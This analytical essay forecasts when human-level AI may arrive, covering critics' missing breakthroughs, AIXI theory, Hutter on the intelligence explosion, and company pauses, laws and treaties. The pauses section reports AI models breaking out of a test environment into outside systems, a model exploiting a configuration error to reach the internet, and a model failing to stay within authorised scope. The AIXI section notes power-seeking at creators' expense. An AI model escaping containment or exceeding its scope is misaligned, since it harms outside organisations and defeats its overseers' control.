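Breakthroughs of this size came in 2017 and 2024, which crudely suggests one about every seven years. If they arrive at random at that average rate, the chance of at least one in the next five years is 51 per cent. If human-level AI needs two more, the chance of getting both within ten years is 42 per cent. Two past events are very weak evidence of the true rate, and the field now has many more researchers and much more compute than in 2017. But the calculation shows why forecasts depend so heavily on how many breakthroughs are still missing, if any.

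### What the critics think is missing

Several prominent researchers believe that language models lack something that more chips and training data won't provide. Yann LeCun, who led Meta's AI research for many years, calls them "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for years that neural networks generalise poorly beyond their training data. According to Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (2026), he disputes that GPT-6 Astra is AGI. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, takes a milder view in *AGI is still a decade away*, an interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He treats what is missing as a set of solvable but hard problems.

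The critics most often cite learning from few examples, continual learning and models of how the world works as missing breakthroughs. Results from 2026 count against some of these claims more than others.

**Learning from few examples.** In *The sample efficiency black hole*, Patel (2026) doubts that training has become much better at extracting skills from little data. He thinks developers have mostly broadened and improved the data instead. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion tokens, or about 26 trillion words, which is roughly 260,000 times the 100 million words a child hears by age 13. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the child also sees and touches things and starts with a brain shaped by evolution, while the model learns far more facts, but the gap is still enormous. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports an experiment in which better designs gained much less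 than better data between 2019 and 2025. This is consistent with Patel's view, though he ran the experiment himself with a colleague.

A trained model can also learn from examples in the text it is working on, without any change to its parameters. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests something close to this. A system has to discover the rules and goals of small video games by playing them without instructions. People can solve all the games. The best model at release scored 0.5 per cent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

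This is strong evidence against the claim that language models can't cope with an unfamiliar task after a little experience. It doesn't fully refute that claim, because developers had six months to train models on similar games, and a model that has practised many small puzzle games may still struggle with an unfamiliar job. It also doesn't show how much data the original training took. Patel's complaint therefore remains unanswered, but the broader claim that these systems only repeat what they have memorised has become very hard to defend.

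**Continual learning.** A model's parameters normally stay fixed after release, so it doesn't keep learning the way people do. Karpathy cites this as one of his main reasons for expecting a long wait, since a user can't tell a model something and count on it to remember. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) argues, much as Millidge does, that laboratories wouldn't need a separate training environment for each skill if they were close to a system that learns like a person.

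ARC-AGI-3 can't settle this, because a player only has to remember what it has learned until the game ends. But the results suggest that workarounds can help a lot. Astra's score rose from 62.7 to 99.9 per cent when the foundation ran it with software that used OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's short-term memory, or context (the material it can take into account at once). The model's parameters did not change.

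An office job can last for years, though, and no model can keep that much experience in its context. Notes and searchable files help, but they are a poor substitute for skill. Developers also release updated models every few months, which is a slow form of continual learning. Naam found that time horizons on real work are much shorter than benchmarks imply. We would expect this if models can't learn on the job, although faulty tools and vague assignments could also explain it. Of the proposed gaps, the lack of continual learning has the best support.

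**World models.** LeCun's main objection is that text teaches a system too little about the physical world. An animal can predict what will happen if it jumps or pushes something, and it uses these predictions to plan. LeCun wants to train systems on video. Too many details could change for a system to predict every pixel, so his systems predict a simplified description of the scene.

To play an ARC-AGI-3 game well, a system has to predict what its moves will do, which requires some kind of model of the game's world. Training mostly on text evidently doesn't prevent a system from forming one. But the games take place on simple grids where every move has a clear effect. They don't test whether a system can predict how a wet towel will fold or how a crowd will move. LeCun may be right about robots and wrong about software. In that case, the date of human-level AI would depend on whether "virtually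 all domains of interest" includes physical work.

**Reliability.** Marcus has long recommended combining neural networks with explicit rules and programs. Developers have partly done this, since current agents write code, run it and check the results. Astra's score also jumped when the same model was run with different software around it, which fits his view that a network alone isn't enough. The 2026 results fit poorly with his more pessimistic claim that neural networks can't deal with new situations. METR's evidence on judgment shows that unreliability is still a problem, but the problem has been shrinking as horizons lengthen, at least on the tasks METR measures.

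Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, expects new ideas to matter more from now on. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he divides recent history into an age of research until 2020, an age of scaling until 2025 and another age of research from 2026. The best models' scores have kept rising since then at least as fast as before, so a lack of ideas hasn't visibly slowed them. This is consistent with Sutskever's view, because much of the recent gain comes from reinforcement learning, which is partly the result of research.

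A missing breakthrough could delay human-level AI without delaying everything that leads up to it. AI systems might become very good at programming and running experiments while they still can't learn a new job over several months. They could then help look for the missing method. If researchers found it in 2032 instead of 2028, they could apply it to about 40 times as much compute, assuming the world's stock of chips keeps doubling every nine months. If the method worked better at large scale, as the transformer does, the late discovery would bring a larger jump than an early one.

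### Neuroscience and brain emulation

The 2012 list also included progress in psychology and neuroscience, which gave AI some of its oldest ideas. Artificial neurons began in 1943 as a simplified description of nerve cells. The layered structure of image-recognition networks such as AlexNet goes back to studies of the visual system in cats, and reinforcement learning grew partly out of research on how animals respond to rewards. More recent advances drew much less on brain research. The transformer's designers wanted a network that was fast to train, and the rule for balancing parameters and training text came from measurements of language models. Neuroscience could matter again for continual learning, which brains can do, but nobody yet understands the brain's method well enough to copy it.

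Brain emulation, which means scanning a brain in enough detail to simulate it on a computer, would avoid the need to understand those principles. Researchers published a wiring map of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, in 1986, but still can't reproduce all of its behaviour. In 2024 a large collaboration published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, some 600,000 times as many as the fly's. A wiring map also leaves out much of what a simulation needs, such as the strength of each connection and how it changes with experience. Emulation is therefore very unlikely to produce human-level AI first, even if AI tools make the mapping much faster.

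## AIXI and what a theory of ideal intelligence adds

Some breakthroughs are theories without a working system. The best-known example in AI is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter described in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that collects as much reward as any agent can, on average over all the worlds a computer could simulate. It needs unlimited computing power, so nobody can build it. Even so, Hutter regards the definition as a large step towards AI, because it turns a vague problem into a precise one. Whether it should change a forecast depends on how much of the difficulty of building human-level AI came from lacking a precise definition.

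### How AIXI chooses an action

At each step, the agent takes an action, and its environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. In chess, for example, the action is a move, the observation is the opponent's reply, and the reward might be 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. The agent tries to collect as much reward as possible. It doesn't know the environment's rules and has only the record of past actions, observations and rewards.

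AIXI's main assumption is that some computer program generates what the agent observes. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff worked out how to make predictions under this assumption. His method keeps every program that reproduces the observations so far and gives a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ), which is the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit. Every extra bit halves the weight, so simpler explanations count more.

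In theory, this method learns from very little data. If the shortest program for the environment is 1,000 bits long, the squared errors in the predicted probabilities add up to at most 693 on average, even over infinitely many steps.

Hutter combined Solomonoff's predictions with planning. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, give the rule in one line, which is easier to read in two. The weight of a sequence of observations and rewards x, given the actions a, is

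w(x_1 … x_n | a_1 … a_n) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), summed over all programs q for which U(q, a_1 … a_n) = x_1 … x_n

and the action at step t is

a_t = arg max Σ max Σ … max Σ (r_t + … + r_(t+m)) × w(x_1 … x_(t+m) | a_1 … a_(t+m))

The symbols mean the following:

- U is the reference machine, a general-purpose computer that runs program q on the agent's actions and prints what the agent then observes.
- ℓ(q) is the length of the program in bits.
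- r_t + … + r_(t+m) is the total reward from now until m steps ahead.
- Each "max" chooses the best action at one step, and the Σ after it adds up the possible observations and rewards that could follow.
- "arg max" means that the agent takes the action with the highest total.

Suppose an agent has two buttons, and only three programs could be running its world. Somebody has already pressed button A once as a demonstration, and it gave a reward of 1.

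| Program length | A pays | B pays | Share of weight before the demonstration | Share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 bits | 0 | 1 | 57% | 0% |
| 10 bits | 1 | 0 | 29% | 67% |
| 11 bits | 1 | 2 | 14% | 33% |

The demonstration rules out the 9-bit program, although it is the simplest. The 10-bit program has twice the weight of the 11-bit one because it is one bit shorter. If the agent has one press left, it should choose A, which yields 1 for certain, over B, which yields 0.67 on average.

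With three presses left, the agent should start with B. Pressing A three times would give a total reward of 3. Pressing B first gives 0.67 on average and also reveals which program is running, so the agent can use the better button for the last two presses. There is a two-thirds chance that A is better, in which case those two presses give 2, and a one-third chance that B is better, in which case they give 4. Their average is 2.67, which brings the expected total to 3.33. AIXI therefore experiments when it has enough time left to use what it learns, without a separate rule for exploration. The full version does the same calculation with infinitely many programs.

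### Why no computer can run it

A computer would have to run each program and check its output to find the ones that fit the record. Some programs run forever without printing the next observation, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can distinguish all of these from programs that are just slow. A computer can get closer to the correct weights by running more programs for longer, but nobody can tell how close it is.

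In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), Hutter constructed AIXItl, a version of AIXI that a computer could run in principle. It considers only programs of at most l bits and lets each compute for at most t operations per step. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward that will follow. Before it starts, AIXItl searches all possible proofs up to a chosen length and keeps only the programs proven never to overestimate their reward. At each step, it runs the remaining programs and takes the action with the highest estimate. Measured by these proven estimates, AIXItl does at least as well as any agent within the same limits whose estimates have a short enough proof.

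Each step takes time of order t × 2^l, because there are about 2^l programs to run. For l = 1,000 bits, or 125 characters of text, that is about 10^301 × t. The proof search that comes first takes even longer, because a proof about a program is usually much longer than the program.

All the AI chips in the world in January 2026 could together perform about 1.5 × 10^22 operations a second. If each program needed a billion operations and AIXItl had one second per step, the chips could run every program up to about 43 bits long, or five characters. Doubling the number of chips would add one bit. If the stock kept doubling every nine months, AIXItl would reach 1,000-bit programs in a little over 700 years, so better hardware alone won't make it practical.

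### A version that learned small games

Veness and colleagues built the first approximation of AIXI that ran on an ordinary workstation. They replaced the set of all programs with a family of prediction trees, which predict the next bit from at most the last 32 to 96 bits of the record. The agent combines all the trees, giving more weight to simpler ones. To plan, it samples random futures from this model and takes more samples of the promising ones.

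The agent came close to the best possible play on eight small problems. The table shows four of them.

| Problem | Steps of experience | Search time per step |
|---|---|---|
| Finding cheese in a small maze | 2,500 | 0.5 seconds |
| Choosing between a door with gold and a door with a tiger | 25,000 | 10.6 seconds |
| Tic-tac-toe against a random opponent | 500,000 | 4.1 seconds |
| Poker with three cards | 5 million | 0.1 seconds |

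The agent started the tiger problem without knowing any of its rules. The agent can listen at the doors before opening one, but what it hears is right only 85 per cent of the time. The reward for finding the gold is 10 and the penalty for finding the tiger is 100, so it has to hear the tiger behind the same door at least twice before opening the other one is worth the risk.

The largest test was a version of the video game Pac-Man with about 10^60 possible states, in which the agent could see only its immediate surroundings. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run away from ghosts. It did not learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes moved erratically in long corridors.

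These results show that the theory can lead to a working program, but the approximation gives up most of AIXI's generality. It performs poorly if its trees can't predict the environment, and Veness and colleagues thought it couldn't handle real images or sound. It also needed random moves during training, because it couldn't plan far enough ahead to account for the benefits of exploring. It used half a million steps of practice on tic-tac-toe, which is a lot for such a simple game. A few years later, neural networks learned dozens of Atari games directly from the screen, and the field mostly followed that approach.

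### A score for general intelligence

In 2007 Hutter and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, turned the theory into a measure of intelligence. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ

Here V is the reward the agent can expect in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes μ. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition. Deep Blue would score poorly because it can only play chess.

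Like AIXI, the score can't be computed, although *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) mentions practical approximations that rank very simple systems consistently. The score also gives an environment that takes 10 bits to describe 2^990 times as much weight as one that takes 1,000 bits. A full description of an office job, including the company and its customers, would probably be much longer than that. A system could therefore get far better at ordinary work with hardly any change in its score, so the score is of little use for tracking progress towards human-level AI.

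*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report for Google DeepMind whose authors include Hutter and Legg, uses the score more loosely. It treats intelligence as a continuum from human level through superintelligence to AIXI. This supports the idea that human level is not a natural ceiling, but the report gives no distances between points on the continuum.

### The choice of reference machine

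A program's length depends on the machine that runs it, much as a text's length depends on its language. An interpreter of fixed length can run one machine's programs on another, so changing the machine adds only a limited number of prediction mistakes. Hutter initially expected the choice of machine to matter little for AIXI too.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that no such guarantee exists for an agent that acts. One of its examples is a "dogmatic" machine on which a strange environment has a very short program. The environment behaves normally as long as the agent follows some fixed rule, such as always pressing A, but if the agent ever breaks the rule, all its later rewards are zero.

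Suppose this environment has 91 per cent of the weight and ordinary environments share the other 9 per cent. Following the rule produces the same experience in both kinds of environment, so the agent never gets evidence against the strange one. If it expects an average reward of 0.2 from obeying, on a scale from 0 to 1, it will obey, because it expects at most 0.09 from disobeying. It may go on pressing A forever, even if B would give far more reward.

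On some reference machines, AIXI built for a different machine has close to the lowest Legg–Hutter score, while any chosen computable agent can have close to the highest. Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is entirely subjective. They also show that an earlier claim about AIXI, that it is Pareto optimal, is true of every agent when all computable environments count. An agent is Pareto optimal if no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in one. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a similar problem for AIXItl, in which a choice of weights stops it from taking any action at all.

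The machines in these proofs are artificial, and nobody would choose one on purpose, but nobody has found a neutral machine either. Making the agent explore deliberately removes some of the danger, though exploration has its own risks. In an example from Hutter's 2003 paper, the first action permanently determines whether the agent gets full reward or none. The agent can't know in advance which action is which, so no agent can do well both in that world and in the version where the outcomes are swapped.

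The practical lesson for timing is that a general learning rule needs good starting assumptions. Genewein and colleagues suggest that collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources may provide these assumptions, as language models' training text already does in part.

### An agent outside its own world

AIXI considers only computable environments but is not itself computable, so none of its hypotheses describes a world that contains AIXI or another agent like it. A real AI system runs on chips that people own and can switch off, and its actions may damage those chips or change its own program.

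Hutter gave an early example of the practical difficulty. A robot may work perfectly until its battery is almost flat and then stop for good, so it has no time to learn from experience that it must recharge. He concluded that such a robot needs some built-in skills, as animals do.

According to Genewein and colleagues, researchers have recently extended the theory to agents that are part of their environment and can reason about other universal agents. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) develops such a framework and still calls AIXI a theoretical gold standard for a single agent. The extension is useful for studying a world with many advanced AI systems, but it doesn't show how quickly a real system could improve itself.

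### What a formal solution does to a forecast

Hutter argues that AI needed more than computing power. With unlimited computing power, a short program could play perfect chess by searching every possible game, but driving a car would still be hard because nobody had written down exactly what to compute. AIXI specifies what to compute. In 2003 Hutter wrote that the theory had reduced AI to "(mere) computational questions", so researchers only had to find an efficient approximation.

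Chess shows how long it can take to get from a definition of ideal play to a machine that plays well. Mathematicians knew the rule for perfect play before electronic computers existed, and in 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could use it with a limited search. Deep Blue beat Kasparov, the world champion, 47 years later. All the progress in between came from better search, better evaluation of positions and faster chips, while the definition of perfect play stayed the same. Someone who knew that definition in 1950 couldn't have used it to predict when a machine would beat the world champion.

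AIXI is also a weak guide to when human-level AI will arrive, because the theory doesn't estimate how much computation an adequate approximation would need. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^15 to 10^16 operations a second. AIXItl with 1,000-bit programs would need more than 10^301 operations per step. We know from the brain, not from AIXI, that human-level intelligence is possible with far less computation. The arrival date depends on how soon researchers find methods about as efficient as the brain, or can afford the computing power for less efficient ones.

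Hutter himself raised a related doubt in 2003. Evolution has in effect carried out an enormous computation, and our genes may store results that guide human reasoning. If so, a short learning algorithm might take far too long to rediscover them, and a simple definition of intelligence would leave out the important part. He called this problem more serious than the other general objections to AI he considered.

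Theory can also come after the invention. Genewein and colleagues compare AIXI to thermodynamics, which doesn't immediately provide a recipe for building an engine. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot founded thermodynamics in 1824. Carnot's work later helped engineers see how much efficiency they could still gain. Genewein and colleagues accept that superintelligence may arrive before its theory is complete, and that this theory hasn't been the main source of progress in AI.

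A theoretical milestone should therefore change a forecast only a little unless it comes with an estimate of the computation required. AIXI is good evidence against the view that general intelligence is too vague a goal to define, but very weak evidence about whether the remaining work will take ten years or a hundred. A theory that led directly to an efficient algorithm could matter much more, especially if abundant hardware already existed.

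### Language models as universal predictors

Later work has connected the theory to systems people use, drawing on the fact that prediction and compression are nearly the same task. If a model gives the next token a probability of one in eight, a computer can store that token in three bits. Better predictions let the computer store text in fewer bits, and Solomonoff's method is the theoretical limit of prediction.

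Genewein and colleagues cite research from 2024 showing that the usual way of training a language model could, in principle, approach this limit, given a large enough model, enough varied data and a training method that finds the right parameters. On this view, a language model roughly approximates the predictor inside AIXI using a feasible amount of computation. The theory then suggests adding planning, which developers now do with reinforcement learning and software that lets a model search and try out actions.

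Other research has reduced the role of explicit planning. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, also predicts its own future actions, so it can look for an action that improves on its predicted behaviour without searching through every possible plan. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) describes an agent called AIQI that doesn't model the environment at all. It predicts the total reward over a fixed number of future steps for each action and generally takes the action with the highest prediction. These agents remain theoretical, but they suggest that a good enough predictor could provide most of what a general agent needs.

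This is some evidence against the claim that language models lack a fundamental ingredient. But a guarantee that assumes unlimited data and computing power doesn't rule out very slow progress in practice. Genewein and colleagues call the arguments incomplete and inconclusive, and list continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning as weaknesses of current models. Some of them also created the theory, so they may be inclined to see its influence in today's systems. The measured progress of language models is better evidence about when human-level AI might arrive.

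The theory is still developing. Hutter, David Quarel and Catt published a textbook on it in 2024 that covers its open problems. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI from agents that maximise reward to agents with more general goals. It also notes that the original AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they gave it. Such results may help researchers understand advanced AI without making it arrive sooner.

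### Hutter on the intelligence explosion

In his 2012 paper, Hutter asks what an intelligence explosion would mean and distinguishes it from a speed explosion. He imagines a society of intelligent programs in a simulated world. If faster computers speed up the programs and their world equally, the inhabitants notice no change, except that events outside seem to slow down. People outside soon can't follow what is happening inside. If the extra computing power is used to add inhabitants instead, society may advance faster, but no individual becomes more intelligent.

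Hutter considers an intelligence explosion implausible with a fixed amount of computing power, even if algorithms improve. He gives little argument for this, and the efficiency gains that researchers have measured since then don't show whether he is right, because compute was growing too.

AIXI's score also sets an upper limit on intelligence, but whether progress toward that limit looks like an explosion depends on the scale used to measure it. Hutter illustrates this with games. Perfect play in tic-tac-toe is easy to find and cannot be beaten. Perfect chess play also exists, but programs can only approach it. Suppose a program's score I rises from 0.9 to 0.99 and then 0.999, with 1 as the limit. Progress on this scale is slowing down, but converting the scores to 1/(1 − I) gives 10, 100 and 1,000, which looks like an explosion. Hutter finds the original scale more natural for chess, but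 he adds that a tiny advantage may decide who wins when very capable agents compete.

He concludes that this century may see a technological explosion that deserves to be called a singularity. It would bring an explosion in speed, but not necessarily in intelligence. He considers disinclination the most likely of the possible obstacles, though still not very likely. He expects competition for computing power to favour ever more intelligent agents, and thinks the end point could be a society of agents close to AIXI.

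The takeoff depends partly on how far intelligence can exceed the human level. If people were already close to the limit, advanced AI would differ from us mostly in speed, and we could understand its decisions by studying them in slow motion. Hutter doubts that we are that close but says he can't rule it out. Go supports his doubt, because programs became much stronger than the best professionals within a few years, even though people had studied the game for many centuries.

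## Regulation, voluntary pauses, racing and disasters

Hutter named disinclination as the most likely obstacle, and the philosopher David Chalmers had reached much the same conclusion two years earlier. Muehlhauser and Salamon cite both for this view in their 2012 paper, though neither Hutter nor Chalmers predicts that people will stop AI.

Chalmers sorts the obstacles to an intelligence explosion into three classes:

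- Structural obstacles. AI systems may be unable to keep building better ones, for instance because each gain leads to a smaller one. Gains of 10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5 and so on would never add up to more than about 21 per cent.
- Correlation obstacles. AI might get much better at programming without getting much better at science or politics.
- Manifestation obstacles. People or AI systems could build better AI but don't. Chalmers calls the causes "defeaters". Situational defeaters are disasters and shortages. Motivational defeaters are disinclination, where nobody wants to go on, and active prevention, where somebody stops those who do.

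Defeaters can arise before or after human-level AI. Advanced AI systems might decline to build successors because their designers made them reluctant or because they expected successors to leave them worse off. But a single system that wanted a successor could still build one, unless other systems stopped it.

### Pauses inside companies

A company can slow its own work faster than anyone else, because its executives only have to give the order. OpenAI did so after an incident in July 2026, when its models broke out of a test environment and into other organisations' systems. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that parts of training stopped for two weeks. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the pause covered reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release. OpenAI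 held its largest planned run for longer, until 28 August according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), while smaller runs and evaluations went ahead. In August OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, and resumed both on 1 October, after 11 days (The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). Before restarting, it had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems and repaired the flaws they found. It also barred internet access. Two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched those that affected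 its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Shelving a release delays customers' access more than it delays research, since a laboratory can still study the model and use it internally. OpenAI still launched another model, GPT-6 Cyber, in early November, according to 第一财经's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026).

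Anthropic paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks in the summer. In November it delayed pretraining, an earlier and more expensive stage, for its next frontier model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that pretraining would begin in January at the earliest, at least six weeks late. The company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by then. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that no safety incident caused the delay, that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work, and that smaller research projects continue. Anthropic has also put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

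Nothing outside a company forces it to keep such a policy. Anthropic used to promise to stop development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it dropped that promise for cases where it lacks a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The November delay fits the weaker rule, because Anthropic had taken the lead on Epoch AI's index three weeks earlier. A pause while the company was behind would be a better test of its resolve.

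A pause can also save money. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, and only 27 per cent went to serving paying users. The rest went to training, research and free users, among other things. Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026) concludes that slower development could please shareholders. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) discusses whether the companies' call to slow down is about safety or strategy. The motive matters more for how long a pause would last than for the date of human-level AI. If investors want lower costs, companies will find it easier to keep development slow.

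### How much time the pauses cost

OpenAI's two pauses add up to 25 days. Its largest run may have been on hold for longer, but for about six weeks at most, since the incident happened in mid-July and the hold ended on 28 August. Including the September pause, OpenAI lost between three and a half and eight weeks of its most advanced reinforcement learning. Anthropic will lose at least six weeks of pretraining, minus whatever the continuing research makes up. At 14 to 16 ECI points a year, six weeks of progress is 1.6 to 1.8 points, or about a third of the margin by which Claude Fable 5.2 beat the previous record.

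The delays don't add up across companies, because any of them can set the next record. If the leader stops for six weeks and the closest rival keeps working, the next record comes six weeks late if the rival is two months behind, but only two weeks late if it is two weeks behind. Google didn't stop, and released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. So the pauses of 2026 probably delayed the frontier by two to six weeks, and companies can recover part of that because new chips keep arriving during a pause.

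Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. That may be right for a company's place in the race, but six weeks is a tiny delay in the arrival of human-level AI.

### Laws

Amodei wants a federal law because a company's voluntary measures don't bind other companies. Under his proposals, companies would have to assess risks before every training run and before using a new model internally. Government agencies or licensed auditors would test models, and a regulator could ban the release of one that was too dangerous. Independent experts would work inside each company with the same access as its staff.

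The proposal with the most direct effect on speed is a waiting period before a new model may help build the next one. Anthropic already waits 14 days before using any model that advances the frontier in this way, with an exception for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. If a company produced a better model every three months, a 90-day wait would keep its researchers always working with the previous version. This would slow research only slightly while AI systems are somewhat useful as researchers, but much more once each new version speeds up research a lot.

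Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, objects that Amodei's plan depends entirely on the regulator. According to Freedom Bunker, he argues that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who could shut it down, and that the rules would favour companies that can afford many lawyers. That could be a serious drawback, but it wouldn't stop the law from slowing AI, and having fewer competitors would probably slow the race.

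Regulators may also not notice when research speeds up. Chan and colleagues point out that current reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI research inside companies or don't specify what to report. They also expect an intelligence explosion to move faster than ordinary policymaking, so governments would have to prepare measures beforehand.

The US government is unlikely to pass such a law soon. In September, President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*). The accord he signed with six technology companies that month covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary. In August, the White House was planning to vet frontier models before their wide release (Siegler, 2026, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*). Vetting would delay releases, but training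 and internal use could continue.

### Agreements between companies

Siegler compared the mood of August to a yellow flag in motor racing, when drivers slow down behind a safety car and may not overtake. But the AI companies had no formal agreement to do the same, and "pacing the frontier" was only under discussion.

In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slower progress could give safety research another year or two. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed in general terms but promised to match him only in admitting outside evaluators, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). In November, OpenAI proposed limiting how far AI may exceed human intelligence and raising the limit as safety methods improve. Such a limit would be hard to enforce without an agreed way to measure that gap.

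Competition law is another obstacle. US antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict output, so companies that jointly limited their training runs might need the government's permission.

An agreement or a law would also have to specify what to slow. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, compares several possible rules, including four from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation:

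- A temporary pause, during which all compute serves customers.
- Minimum shares of compute, such as 70 per cent for customers and 25 per cent for published safety research.
- A lag of nine months on the models that companies use for AI research.
- A ceiling on the risk of catastrophe, such as 1 per cent a month for each company, with outside assessors as judges.

The minimum shares would leave 5 per cent of compute for making AI more capable, a tenth of the 50 per cent that Gan assumes at full speed. In his model, the speed of research grows with the square root of its compute, so research would run at about a third of full speed.

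A risk ceiling has a less predictable effect, because the delay depends on how fast safety research reduces risk. Gan models the 18 months that the AI Futures Project expects between the full automation of software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. By the end of that period, a model without protection would be 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research would have to halve the risk almost six times. With all compute on safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, and all of them together take about 17. If a rival limits the acceptable delay to a year, development can last at most 30 months instead of 18. If safety research were less than 57 per cent as productive as assumed, the 17 months would become more than 30, and no rule could both keep risk below the ceiling and meet the deadline.

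At the assumed productivity, the version of one such policy with the shortest delay starts with 7.5 months of safety research and then follows the original schedule, so every milestone comes 7.5 months late. These numbers illustrate how the rules work, but they are poor forecasts because they rest on the AI Futures Project's judgments, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk.

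### Treaties

A treaty could slow AI in several countries at once. Without one, a leading country can slow down only until a rival overtakes it. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. The United States could therefore delay by at most about a year without losing first place. The upper end of the "year or two" Amodei wants would probably require China to slow down too.

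Governments could watch for large violations of a limit on compute, since big data centres show up in satellite images and use a lot of electricity. Smaller sites are easier to hide. A limit also wouldn't stop algorithms from improving, which makes a given amount of hardware more capable over time, so governments would have to keep lowering the limit for it to have the same effect.

In September the United States and China agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and on further talks, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Such talks could lead to a treaty, but neither country has accepted a limit on development.

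People have held back from useful or powerful technologies before. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) lists biological weapons, nuclear power, human cloning and changes to the human germline. These cases show that safety fears and taboos can restrain a technology for decades, but most of them offered much less profit than AI. Nuclear power is the closest comparison, and some countries kept building reactors while others stopped.

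### The race between companies and countries

Fear of a rival is the usual reason for not slowing down. Chalmers asked cadets and staff at the US Military Academy at West Point whether the armed forces might try to prevent advanced AI. They thought not, because prevention would only make it more likely that another country built it first. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, spoke of "an incredible feeling of urgency to advance" at the August briefing where the company explained its pauses, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). He said part of the urgency was to prepare for similar developments outside OpenAI.

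A race can speed up AI by attracting money and by making companies skip precautions. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled the second effect in 2016. In their model, each team chooses how careful to be, and being more careful slows it down. Teams are less careful when there are more of them or when they know more about each other's progress. Public reports on each company's progress, which several of the proposed laws would require, could therefore make companies less careful.

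People disagree about how much time a race saves, for several reasons. When suppliers have sold out of memory chips, competition among buyers mostly raises the price and determines who gets the chips. Rival laboratories also keep their methods secret and repeat one another's failed experiments, which a joint project could avoid. Haste can lead to incidents that delay work by more time than it saved. OpenAI might well have lost less time if it had secured its research systems before July.

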